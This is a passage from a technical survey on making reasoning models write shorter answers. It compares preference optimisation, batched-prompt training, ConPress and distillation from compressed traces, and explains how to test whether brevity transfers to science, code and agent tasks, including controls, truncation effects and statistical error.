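Many of the failures in the previous section begin when a length term in the reward competes with correctness. A developer can avoid this conflict by encouraging shorter answers through the choice of training examples, a token limit shared by several problems, or the text a smaller model learns to imitate.

### Learning from the shortest correct answers

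A reasoning model's answers to the same question vary widely in length. The simplest alternative to a length penalty is to sample several answers, keep the shortest correct one and fine-tune the model on it. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in that answer, so the model learns to be brief only because the shortest correct answer was selected.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the long answers too. It trains on pairs, here the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question, and minimizes

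$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_0(y_s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where *y<sub>s</sub>* is the short answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the long one, π the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> the original model and β a constant. The loss falls when the short answer gains probability relative to the long one. In both methods the model writes all its answers before training starts, which is simpler to run than reinforcement learning with new rollouts at every step.

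Arora and Zanette tried fine-tuning and DPO on the same 3,200 problems they used for their length penalty. Sampling eight answers per problem gave about 2,200 usable answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2,500 from the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO shortened answers only at the highest of the three learning rates they tested. For comparison, they also cut off the original model's answers at limits between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. Fine-tuning and DPO both appeared to do worse than this cut-off, which needs no training, and worse than the length penalty.

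Later experiments mostly support the verdict on fine-tuning. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that training on the shortest correct answers changed average length by less than 1% on two models and cut it by 6% on a third. A likely reason is that a short answer and a typical one share most of their tokens. Fine-tuning trains on all of them, so the few choices that made the answer short, such as stopping instead of rechecking, contribute little to the training signal. Fine-tuning also selects answers only once, whereas reinforcement learning selects again at every step.

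DPO contrasts the two answers directly, but with long text its loss can fall almost to zero while the model may still write much the same answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and the long answer has 10,000 tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of each token by just 0.005, the total falls by 50 and the term inside σ rises by 5. Since σ(5) is 0.993, the loss is then almost zero.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, use a loss based on the average probability per token, so length alone can't satisfy it:

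$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

Here *p<sub>s</sub>* and *p<sub>l</sub>* are the geometric mean probabilities of the tokens in the short and long answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 1,389 problems, kept only the problems the model always solved, and trained for 50 steps on about 400 pairs. These are their results for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

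| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,223 tokens; 92.2% | 1,677; 91.8% |
| Fine-tuning on shortest answers | 3,844; 91.0% | 805; 89.4% |
| DPO | 2,823; 92.0% | 1,059; 92.8% |
| New loss | 2,033; 91.4% | 796; 93.0% |

This result is much more favorable to preference training than Arora and Zanette's. Hong and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette released. Across six mathematics benchmarks, its answers were 42% shorter than the original model's, and its accuracy was 1.9 points lower on average. The new loss shortened answers by 54% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. But the released model was trained with only one setting of α, and the two methods used different training problems.

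The disagreement over plain DPO probably comes from details such as the learning rate and the choice of problems. Deng and colleagues also ran it on the 7-billion-parameter model and got answers 31% shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 37.9% to 32.1%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers shortened by a similar amount and average accuracy rose slightly. A developer who tries DPO will probably need to tune it and check hard problems separately.

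In a side experiment, Hong and colleagues trained on the 52 problems that the model never solved, so both answers in every pair were wrong. Answers to MATH500 still became 26% shorter, with accuracy almost unchanged. The loss favors shorter answers whether or not they are right, so the developer has to account for correctness when selecting the pairs.

### Several problems under one limit

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (BCR; Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts three mathematics problems in one prompt and gives the model 5,120 tokens to solve them all. The reward is twice the share of correct answers, plus 1 if all three answers appear in the required format.

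The model earns 3 points for three correct answers. If it spends so long on the first two that the software cuts it off before the third, it earns 2 × 2/3 and loses the format point, for a total of 1.33. If it had finished but got the third answer wrong, it would have earned 2.33. Running out of room therefore lowers the reward more than a wrong answer does, and verbose work on one problem can leave too little room for the next ones.

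This is a form of truncation, but unlike a fixed limit on each answer, it lets the model use the tokens it saves on an easy problem for a hard one. Yang and colleagues suggest a limit of about half of what the model would normally write for the whole group. In their tests, a limit of 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy, and a limit of 6,144 reduced the savings.

They also argue that limits are better than penalties in general, because training collapsed when they added a linear length penalty to the same setup. But that penalty applied to every response, right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't test the more careful designs described earlier.

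### Learning from crowded prompts

Models write less per question when a prompt contains several, even without a tight limit. Deng and colleagues found that adding "1+1=?" after a mathematics question shortened the reasoning on the original question by 43% for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The difficulty of the added question made little difference. An instruction to be concise shortened the reasoning by about half as much.

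Putting several questions in one prompt is a poor way to save tokens at inference time. With three questions per prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 91.6% to 60.8%. ConPress uses such prompts only to produce training data.

1. The model answers three questions in one response, with a 32,000-token limit that it rarely reaches.
2. The software splits the response into separate solutions and discards the wrong ones.
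3. For each question, it keeps the shortest correct solution.
4. The model trains on that solution paired with the question alone.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, 24,000 responses should have yielded about 72,000 solutions. The software recovered 51,000, of which 84.9% were correct. The correct solutions were about 60% of the expected 72,000, close to the 60.8% in the MATH500 test. Much of the apparent loss from asking questions together may therefore come from missing or badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning.

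The final step is the same fine-tuning that had little effect with ordinary short answers. It has more effect here because crowded prompts produce correct solutions much shorter than the model normally writes, and the model learns to imitate them.

### When questions come one at a time

ConPress trains on single questions, so it should shorten answers to them. BCR never trains on them, so its savings there depend on generalization. Its training prompt lists several problems but doesn't mention the token limit or ask for brevity. Training reinforces a way of writing each solution, such as committing to one method and skipping a second check, and the same weights produce the solution when the problem comes alone. The table shows that the savings carry over to single questions, although the model could have learned to be brief only when it sees a list. Changes are relative to each starting model.

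| Method | Starting model | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCR | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | −40%; −3.8 points | −63%; −6.7 |
| BCR | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −28%; +0.4 | −16%; +13.3 |
| ConPress | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −51%; −0.4 | −33%; −0.4 |
| ConPress | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −45%; +0.8 | −18%; −0.4 |
| ConPress | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −60%; +0.4 | −34%; −2.4 |

Yang and colleagues call their result a "free lunch" and say their method maintains or improves accuracy throughout. The first row contradicts this, with a loss of 3.8 points on MATH500, or 19 problems. The gain of 13.3 points on AIME is only four problems, and the scores appear to come from a single attempt at each of the 30. The smaller model had to fit three solutions into 5,120 tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model had 8,000, but the larger model's limit was not obviously looser relative to the models'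 usual answer lengths. The larger model may have had more reasoning that it could do without.

ConPress shortens the search for a solution as well as the rechecking that follows it. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1,598 fewer reasoning tokens per question, and about 40% of the cut came before the first correct answer. On AIME 2025 that share was 93%, so on hard problems the method mostly shortened the search, which is riskier than removing rechecking.

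### Distilling from shorter reasoning

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate text from a larger teacher. The student also picks up any wordiness in that text, so shortening the text before training seems like an obvious fix.

*When Internalization Fails* (Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to reduce reasoning on competition mathematics. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B.

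Truncation was the crudest method. The student trained on the teacher's full written reasoning, and software cut off the student's own reasoning after a set number of tokens. The student then wrote more in the text that followed, which undermined the saving. A penalty that counts only the chain of thought likewise encourages a model to write more outside it.

They also tried shortening the traces gradually during training, hoping the student would learn to do the missing steps internally. This works on simple tasks but helped little here, where the reasoning is long and varied.

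Training directly on short text worked better. The best short text to train on was the explanation that the teacher model writes after its reasoning, which beat generic summaries of the same length. The teacher's output already includes this explanation, so no extra model is needed to write it.

Even the best shortened trace can be a worse training target than the full one. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two instruction-following models shorten about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers to 9–21% of their original length, then trained four students on the full or shortened versions. Students trained on shortened traces gave answers 3 to 19 times shorter, but full traces gave the highest accuracy in every configuration. Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.6% when trained on full traces from the more verbose teacher, and 83.4% and 81.7% when trained on the two shortened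 versions.

Part of that gap may come from less training, since every student made one pass through its data and short traces contain fewer tokens. Most of the students were also still learning to reason, and a length penalty can hold a model back at that stage. But gpt-oss-20B, which was already a reasoning model, also lost 5 to 8 points.

Griot and colleagues also cut full traces to the length of the shorter rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen student usually did worse with the cut traces than with the rewrites. The larger students did about as well with either, but the 9-billion-parameter one wrote a median of 316 reasoning tokens with the cut traces, compared with 148 with the rewrites. For mathematics, *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recommends keeping the original structure of the reasoning and not deleting operators, constraints or intermediate values.

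Small student models can also lose the ability to end their answers. After full fine-tuning on one set of rewritten traces, the 0.8-billion-parameter student hit the 8,192-token limit on 23% of questions, even though its typical answer was short. Average length would not reveal this, so a developer would have to count unfinished answers to see it.

### Cost, control and accuracy

The table lists these methods alongside Arora and Zanette's penalty. The accuracy figures come from different tests and starting models, so they indicate the risk of losing accuracy but can't be used to rank the methods.

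| Method | Reported cost | What sets the length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | About 20 hours on 4 GPUs (1.5B) or 8 (7B) | The coefficient α | −1.9 points on average in Hong and colleagues' tests (7B) |
| Preference pairs, new loss | About 22,000 rollouts, then 50 steps on 4 GPUs | Choice of pairs and length of training | −0.3 on average (7B) |
| ConPress | 84 GPU-hours (7B) | Questions per prompt | 0.0 on average (7B) |
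| BCR | 200 GPU-hours (1.5B); 720 (4B) | The shared token limit | −3.8 (1.5B) or +0.4 (4B) on MATH500 |
| Distillation from rewritten traces | 283,000 teacher traces and their rewrites | How hard the rewriting model cuts | 2 to 8.5 points below full traces |

Preference training saves less compute than one would expect from its 50 steps. Hong and colleagues' pairs took 22,000 rollouts, nearly as many as the 25,600 in Arora and Zanette's run, and generating text uses a large part of the compute in either method. The advantage is more in simplicity, since a developer can sample once, inspect the data and try several settings on it. Distillation makes sense mainly for a developer who already plans to train a student model. The shorter traces speed up that training by a factor of 2 to 7.6, but the teacher has to generate the full versions first.

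All of these methods give only loose control over length. With ConPress, packing more questions into each prompt raised the average saving on MATH500 and GSM8K from 36% to 54%, with most of the increase reached by four questions. BCR's limit applies to a group of problems in training, so it is little help in predicting how long any one answer will be later. A developer who needs answers near a particular length, or wants users to choose one, still needs a reward that includes the target, as in L1. For someone who only wants a verbose model to write less, ConPress or preference pairs are a sensible first attempt, and either gives a baseline that a length penalty should have to beat.

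## Designing a test of whether brevity carries over

A model that has learned to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens may write less on every task, or only on problems like those it trained on. Mathematics scores can't show which. Comparing average lengths on a coding benchmark before and after training isn't enough either, because token limits, ordinary training and chance can all distort the comparison. A sound test has six steps.

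1. **Pick new tasks at several distances from the training data.** Shorter answers to science questions don't imply shorter programs.
2. **Train matched models.** Run the same training from the same starting model with and without the penalty, several times each, to isolate what the penalty changed.
3. **Choose when to stop training on mathematics alone.** Picking the checkpoint that does best on the new task would exaggerate the transfer.
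4. **Set a generous token limit and count the responses that reach it.** Otherwise a model can gain accuracy just by finishing more of its answers.
5. **Sample several responses to each problem, with the same prompts and settings for every model.** Length and correctness both vary a lot between attempts.
6. **Compare length and accuracy together, problem by problem.** Fewer tokens are a saving only if the answers are still right as often.

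### How new the task is

A task counts as new here if it was absent from the training that shortened the model's answers, even though the model has usually seen plenty of code and science in earlier training. The table lists four degrees of novelty for a model trained to give shorter answers on mathematics.

| Degree of novelty | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of the same kind | Olympiad problems | Whether the model still reasons at length when it has to |
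| New subject, similar answer format | GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science | Whether the brevity depends on mathematical content |
| New kind of output | Programs, detailed instructions, open-ended text | Whether the answer still contains everything it needs |
| Multi-step work with tools | SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software | Whether the model still takes the necessary actions |

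In the LEASH study, Li and colleagues tested transfer only on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of expert knowledge. These benchmarks are weak evidence about the last two rows of the table. Each answer is a single letter, so a model can't leave out part of it, as it could leave an edge case out of a program. The model also never has to decide whether to run another test or open another file.

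Reasoning also adds less accuracy on these benchmarks. Wani and colleagues divide the accuracy points gained from reasoning by the factor by which it multiplies the token count. For GPT-5.2 at medium effort, this ratio was 8.0 on AIME 2025 and 3.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but only 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. A model can lose much of its reasoning and keep its score on a benchmark where reasoning adds little.

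Some tests cover a wider range of tasks. *Correct, Concise and Complete* trains on mathematics alone and reports results on science questions, commonsense reasoning, code and long documents. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) includes open-ended writing in its tests.

When a model uses tools, a test should count steps, total tokens and running time for the whole task rather than the length of each response, because shorter responses can come with more steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of 1,000 tokens each before training and 30 steps of 700 after it. Its responses are 30% shorter, but it generates 21,000 tokens instead of 20,000. If the software keeps every response in the prompt, the agent also processes about 60% more of its own earlier text again as input.

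### Three outcomes and a transfer ratio

On a new task, the result can go three ways.

- **Length falls and accuracy holds.** The brevity has carried over at no visible cost, provided the task needs enough reasoning for a loss to show.
- **Length falls and accuracy falls.** The model has carried over a habit of stopping early without the judgement of when it is safe.
- **Length does not fall.** Whatever the model learned is specific to the training task.

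*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the last outcome. It fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 of the models' own solutions, many of them cut to the shortest opening from which an ordinary model could reach the answer. The models learned by imitation rather than from a length penalty, but the test of transfer is the same. After training, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote 35% less on mathematics but 41% more on LiveCodeBench and 23% more on GPQA, while accuracy barely changed on all three.

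A transfer ratio puts such results on one scale by dividing the length reduction on the new task by the reduction on the training task:

$$T = \frac{1 - L'_{\text{new}}/L_{\text{new}}}{1 - L'_{\text{train}}/L_{\text{train}}}$$

Here *L* is the average length before shortening and *L′* the average length after. A ratio of 1 means the whole percentage saving carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means responses got longer. Fan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model has a ratio of about −1.2 on code.

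The ratio depends on which problems represent the training task. After the mastery-gated training described earlier, Li and colleagues at Xiaomi measured length cuts of 31.8% on LiveCodeBench, 31.7% on AIME 2025 and 41.6% on MATH500. The ratio for code is 1.0 against AIME but 0.76 against MATH500. Unseen problems of the same difficulty as the training set are the fairest choice. The ratio also becomes unstable when the saving on the training task is small, and it leaves out accuracy. A developer should therefore report it with both percentage cuts and the accuracy scores on both tasks.

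### What to compare the model with

Comparing the trained model with the model before this training shows the total change in length that a user would notice. Ordinary training changes length too, so isolating the penalty's effect also requires a control model given the same training without the penalty.

The same problem affects transfer. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on full-length solutions from the same problem collection, and its responses on LiveCodeBench grew by 27%. Much of the 41% increase may therefore come from fine-tuning on those problems, whatever the length of the solutions. Measured against this second model, the transfer ratio is about −0.3 instead of −1.2. The second model is an imperfect control because the original model didn't generate the full-length solutions itself.

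Many studies of new methods do not compare the method with its underlying training algorithm using the same amount of compute. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in *ExpThink*, where a correct answer earns full reward only if it is close in length to the shortest correct answer found so far.

Another necessary control is to tell the original model to be concise, since this takes almost no effort. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes a comparison between a model trained only with a length penalty and the original model told to avoid unnecessary steps. Fan and colleagues told the original 7-billion-parameter model to think within 8,000 tokens. This saved 6% on mathematics with no loss of accuracy, and 23% on GPQA, where accuracy fell from 53.5% to 46.5%. Because the effects of an instruction can also vary widely between tasks, a trained model should have to beat it on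 each one. A developer should try several wordings, since a badly chosen instruction is easy to beat.

The remaining control is to compare accuracy at equal token budgets. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to be brief. Cutting off its responses at 2,048 tokens lowered average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93% of responses hit the limit. Models trained to be brief used about the same number of tokens on average and stayed within 1.4 points of the original score.

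This shows that training did more than make responses end sooner. But the comparison gives the trained model an advantage, because it can use tokens saved on easy problems for hard ones, while a fixed cut-off can't. For a fuller comparison, researchers can run each model at several token limits and plot its accuracy against the number of tokens it actually used.

### How a token limit imitates a gain in skill

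Li and colleagues at Xiaomi trained a model only on mathematics, yet its accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose by 3.7 points while its responses became 32% shorter. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at programming. Many of the original model's responses had run past the token limit and scored nothing. After training, about 18% of those fitted within the limit and received full credit, and the researchers attribute the rise to this. For this to explain the whole rise, the limit must have been cutting off about a fifth of all responses before training.

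In a hypothetical example of how large this effect can be, a model attempts 100 programming problems under a token limit, before and after training for brevity.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that finish | 70 | 90 |
| Correct among those | 56 | 66 |
| Responses cut off | 30 | 10 |
| Would have been correct if allowed to finish | 16 | 4 |
| **Accuracy under the limit** | **56%** | **66%** |
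| **Accuracy with room to finish** | **72%** | **70%** |

The model scores 10 points higher on the benchmark, although it has become slightly worse at programming. A user who faces the same limit still benefits, but the gain is in efficiency and would disappear for a user with a higher limit.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) formalises this by splitting accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\rho)\,a_{\text{finished}} + \rho\,a_{\text{cut}}$$

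Here ρ is the truncation rate, the share of responses that reach the limit, and the two *a* terms are the accuracies of finished and cut-off responses. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, those accuracies were 99.0% and 31.8%. Lowering ρ will therefore usually raise the score, even if the model hasn't become able to solve any new problems.

Comparing only the finished responses misleads in the other direction. In the invented example, their accuracy falls from 80% to 73%, mostly because the 20 responses that now finish are on harder problems. Raising the limit and testing again is a better remedy, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends it whenever a low score comes with a high truncation rate. In one of its examples, doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowered the truncation rate from 3.0% to 0.2% and raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

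Some responses never finish, however high the length limit is. When Nohara and colleagues doubled their limit, truncation rates stayed about the same. A developer can stop raising the limit once the truncation rate is close to zero or no longer falls, and should report the remaining rate.

Multiple-choice tests offer a simple check for this problem, because the score from random guessing is known. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it is 25%. Bian and colleagues report that their training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 16.0% to 25.4%, and they take this as evidence that brevity helps on questions about knowledge. To score 16%, the original model must often have failed to give a readable answer, probably because many of its responses hit the limit of 16,384 tokens. The trained model finished more often and scored about as well as chance, so the gain doesn't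 show whether its scientific reasoning improved.

### How large a difference has to be

AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers each of *n* problems once and gets a share *p* right, the standard error of its score is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 9 points on AIME and 2.2 points on a 500-problem test. The standard error of the difference between two independently tested models is about 1.4 times as large, or 13 points on AIME. The AIME figures are approximate, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error formulas when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

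Part of this error comes from which responses the model happens to produce. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly. Its scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024, but only 0.3 on MATH500. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) still reports a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME with 32 responses per problem, so a one-point gap between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

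The rest of the error comes from the choice of problems, and sampling more responses to each problem doesn't remove it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several models' gains on AIME 2024 didn't carry over to AIME 2025, the same kind of exam a year later. Giving both models the same problems and comparing their scores problem by problem reduces this error, because a hard problem then lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an error of about 6 points for the difference between two models tested independently, 4 points with matched problems, and 1 to 2 points when each problem's score is also averaged over many responses.

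Related problems make a test effectively smaller than it looks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that the true error can be more than three times the simple estimate when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. Bugs from the same software project probably have a similar effect.

All of these errors concern a single trained model, and a second training run may produce a different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the training seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. With length penalties, scores can vary far more between runs, because training with the same reward can be stable in one run and collapse in the next. Testing a claim about a training method therefore requires several training runs, not just repeated tests of one model.

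The size of the test matters most for the claim that accuracy did not fall. A small test will often show no significant loss because it can't detect one. To establish that accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, a developer needs a standard error of about 1 point or less.

### One answer or the most common answer

Single-answer accuracy is the average share of responses that are correct. A vote among many responses can become more accurate while single answers get worse. Nohara and colleagues use the term "mode accuracy" for the share of problems on which the vote is right. For code, they count two programs as the same answer if both give the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

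An invented example shows how the two measures come apart. A model answers two problems many times, with either short or long reasoning.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A: correct responses | 90% | 60% |
| Problem B: correct responses | 30% | 45% |
| Problem B: most frequent wrong answer | 50% | 20% |
| Single-answer accuracy | 60% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 50% | 100% |

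Long reasoning makes the answers to problem A less consistent, which lowers single-answer accuracy but doesn't change the most common answer. On problem B, it spreads the wrong responses across enough different answers that the correct one becomes the most common. A test that reported only single-answer accuracy would not show how long reasoning affects the most common answer.

A fair comparison of majority voting also has to count tokens, since shorter responses allow more votes from the same number of tokens. Bian and colleagues did this when they compared their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original on AIME 2024. At 200,000 tokens per problem, the trained model was 12.2 points more accurate. The original levelled off at 33.3% from 16 responses onward, while the trained model reached 50.0% with 512, a difference of five problems out of 30. The token limit may also have lowered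 the original's accuracy, because its responses averaged 12,300 tokens under a limit of 16,384, and a response that is cut off before it reaches an answer adds no useful vote.

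## What happened when models shortened on mathematics met other tasks

Models trained to give shorter answers on mathematics usually write less on other tasks too. Answers to science questions often shrink by about the same percentage as answers to competition math problems. Code and answers to questions about long documents tend to shrink less, and in a few tests they did not shrink at all. Accuracy mostly holds steady, but several of the reported gains and losses depend on how researchers ran the tests.

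The widest set of tests comes from Li and colleagues at Xiaomi, who trained MiMo-7B-RL only on mathematics, using their mastery-gated penalty. They tested a checkpoint that had lost about 3 points of accuracy on AIME. The last column gives the transfer ratio against AIME 2025.

| Benchmark | Content | Length | Accuracy (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | −31.7% | −1.7 | 1 |
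| MATH500 | Easier mathematics | −41.6% | −0.8 | 1.31 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | −34.8% | −0.4 | 1.10 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 | 1.05 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | −31.8% | +3.7 | 1.00 |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 | 0.72 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 | 0.70 |

Answers became at least 22% shorter on every test, and no score outside mathematics fell by more than 1.3 points. The gain on LiveCodeBench probably comes from programs that used to exceed the token limit but now fit within it. When MATH500 replaces AIME as the baseline, the five ratios outside mathematics range from 0.53 to 0.84, so the extra saving on easy mathematics did not fully carry over.

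The two lowest ratios have plausible explanations. Solving a logic-grid puzzle means ruling out many arrangements, and skipping some risks a wrong answer. IFEval's instructions often specify what the response must contain, so part of the response's length is text the user asked for.

These figures describe one checkpoint from one training run, with no control model trained without the penalty.

### From single answers to agents

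Li and colleagues also tested whether brevity carries over to agent tasks, using MiMo-V2-Flash, a much larger model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. An agent works in rounds, and in each round it writes some text and a command, then reads the command's output. The penalty in these experiments was based on the length of responses, not the number of rounds.

In the first experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model for 80 steps on mathematics, code and logic problems without tools. They then tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, with its chain of thought switched off. The average number of rounds fell from 110 to 96, and the share of bugs it fixed fell from 73.4% to 72.3%. This shows that a penalty on single answers can change how many actions an agent takes, though the training included code, so the transfer is not from mathematics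 alone. The researchers give no token count for this test, so the saving in text is unknown.

In the second experiment, the researchers reversed the setup. They trained the model as a coding agent for 100 steps with its chain of thought switched on, then tested it on both agent tasks and ordinary questions.

| Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 72.1% → 70.3% | 105,000 → 34,200 | −67% |
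| AIME 2025 | 86.5% → 85.3% | 29,300 → 21,900 | −25% |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.2% → 76.0% | 23,300 → 17,700 | −24% |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.3% → 84.5% | 24,900 → 14,000 | −44% |

On the software tasks, the agent went from 96 rounds to 46, and tokens per round fell 32%, from about 1,090 to 740. It therefore saved more by taking fewer rounds than by writing less in each. The 1.8-point loss amounts to nine bugs out of 500, which could be due to chance if the agent attempted each bug once.

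Ordinary questions have no rounds to skip, so transfer from agent work is better measured against the 32% cut per round. On that basis, the transfer ratios are about 0.8 for AIME, 0.75 for LiveCodeBench and 1.4 for GPQA. The habit of writing less therefore seems to have carried over almost fully to mathematics and code, and more than fully to science. The ratio for mathematics and code is lower, at a little under 0.4, when measured against the total cut in agent work, which includes skipped rounds.

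Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *RoRecomp*, report a similar drop in actions when the training task was agent work. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. With their method, the model made 3.3 tool calls per question, compared with 6.2 under ordinary reinforcement learning, and its average score was slightly higher (52.2 versus 51.5). Training and testing both involved search, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new task, but it suggests that agents make many unnecessary calls.

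### Science and knowledge questions

Models trained to give shorter answers in mathematics usually keep most of the saving on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, from September 2026, describes two ways of training Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Both treat the parts of a response where the model is least confident as expendable, and discourage them once the response exceeds a length limit. One does this through the term that normally keeps the model close to its original version, and the other through each token's advantage.

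The researchers then tested both models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The original model averaged 4,401 tokens and 59.6% accuracy across the four. The first method cut the average length to 935 tokens with 60.6% accuracy, and the second cut it to 1,179 tokens with 57.7%.

These are cuts of 79% and 73%, slightly larger than the 69% and 67% on mathematics. However, the tests stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,683 on AIME. Many of its mathematics responses must have hit the limit, so the results understate the saving on mathematics and make the transfer look more complete than it was.

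In the LEASH study, Li and colleagues found that nearly all of the savings carried over to other tasks with a small model, and about three quarters with a larger one. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 63% less on mathematics and 64% less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a target of 12,000 tokens, wrote 26% less on mathematics and 20% less on the other two benchmarks. The abstract also mentions coding and instruction following, but the paper reports no results for either.

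With a stricter target of 8,000 tokens, the larger model lost more than 5 points on mathematics but only 0.6 on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where reasoning helps less. A developer who checked only those two benchmarks would have concluded that the stricter target barely hurt performance.

Deng and colleagues tested ConPress on the science and engineering part of MMLU, which also includes some mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 37% less and scored 0.4 points lower. On mathematics benchmarks, it had written 49% less on average. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote 33% less, close to its 34% on mathematics, and scored 1.1 points lower. ConPress uses only fine-tuning, so brevity can carry over to other tasks without reinforcement learning.

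### Why the results on GPQA disagree

The table compares six methods on a hard mathematics test, a science test and a programming test. Each entry gives the change in length and accuracy from the starting model. The mathematics test is AIME 2024 for ExpThink and AIME 2025 for the other five methods.

| Method | Starting model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery gate | MiMo-7B-RL | −32%; −1.7 | −35%; −0.4 | −32%; +3.7 |
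| Tokens after the first correct answer | Qwen3-8B | −25%; −4.6 | −24%; 0.0 | −11%; −1.4 |
| LEASH, 12,000-token target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −22%; −1.3 | −21%; +0.9 | not reported |
| RoRecomp | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −76%; −7.1 | −52%; −5.0 | −53%; +1.1 |
| ExpThink | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −48%; +0.4 | −61%; +12.0 | −30%; +1.6 |
| Dynamic outlier truncation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −62%; +8.6 | not reported | −38%; +3.0 |

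The most striking disagreement is on GPQA, where RoRecomp lost 5 points and ExpThink gained 12 from the same starting model. The trained models scored almost the same, 48.5% and 47.2%, but the starting model scored 53.5% in the RoRecomp tests and 35.2% in the ExpThink tests.

The smaller distilled model has the same problem. Its original version scored 17.2% on GPQA in the LEASH tests but 36.4% in the RoRecomp tests. Training with LEASH raised the score to 22.7%, which is still below chance, so this gain is as weak as ExpThink's as evidence about scientific reasoning.

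The five-point loss on GPQA with RoRecomp could also be due to chance if the model answered each question once, since it amounts to ten of 198 questions. But accuracy fell at both stages of the comparison, from 53.5% to 51.5% with ordinary training and then to 48.5% with RoRecomp.

### How much the brevity training itself contributed

Unlike most of these comparisons, the RoRecomp study includes a control model that received the same training on the same mathematics problems without the new method. RoRecomp changes which sampled answers each update uses and leaves the reward unchanged. It trains first on the shorter correct answers and the longer wrong ones, and saves the rest for occasional later updates.

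For the 7-billion-parameter model, average length developed as follows.

| Test | Original | Ordinary training | With RoRecomp | Cut due to RoRecomp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks | 8,901 | 4,161 | 2,304 | 45% |
| GPQA | 7,985 | 4,718 | 3,817 | 19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 12,978 | 7,721 | 6,070 | 21% |

The transfer ratio is about 0.7 on both tests outside mathematics, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, when measured against the original model. Against the control, it is 0.43 on GPQA and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratios against the control are about 0.6. RoRecomp's own effect was therefore about half as strong on these tests as on mathematics.

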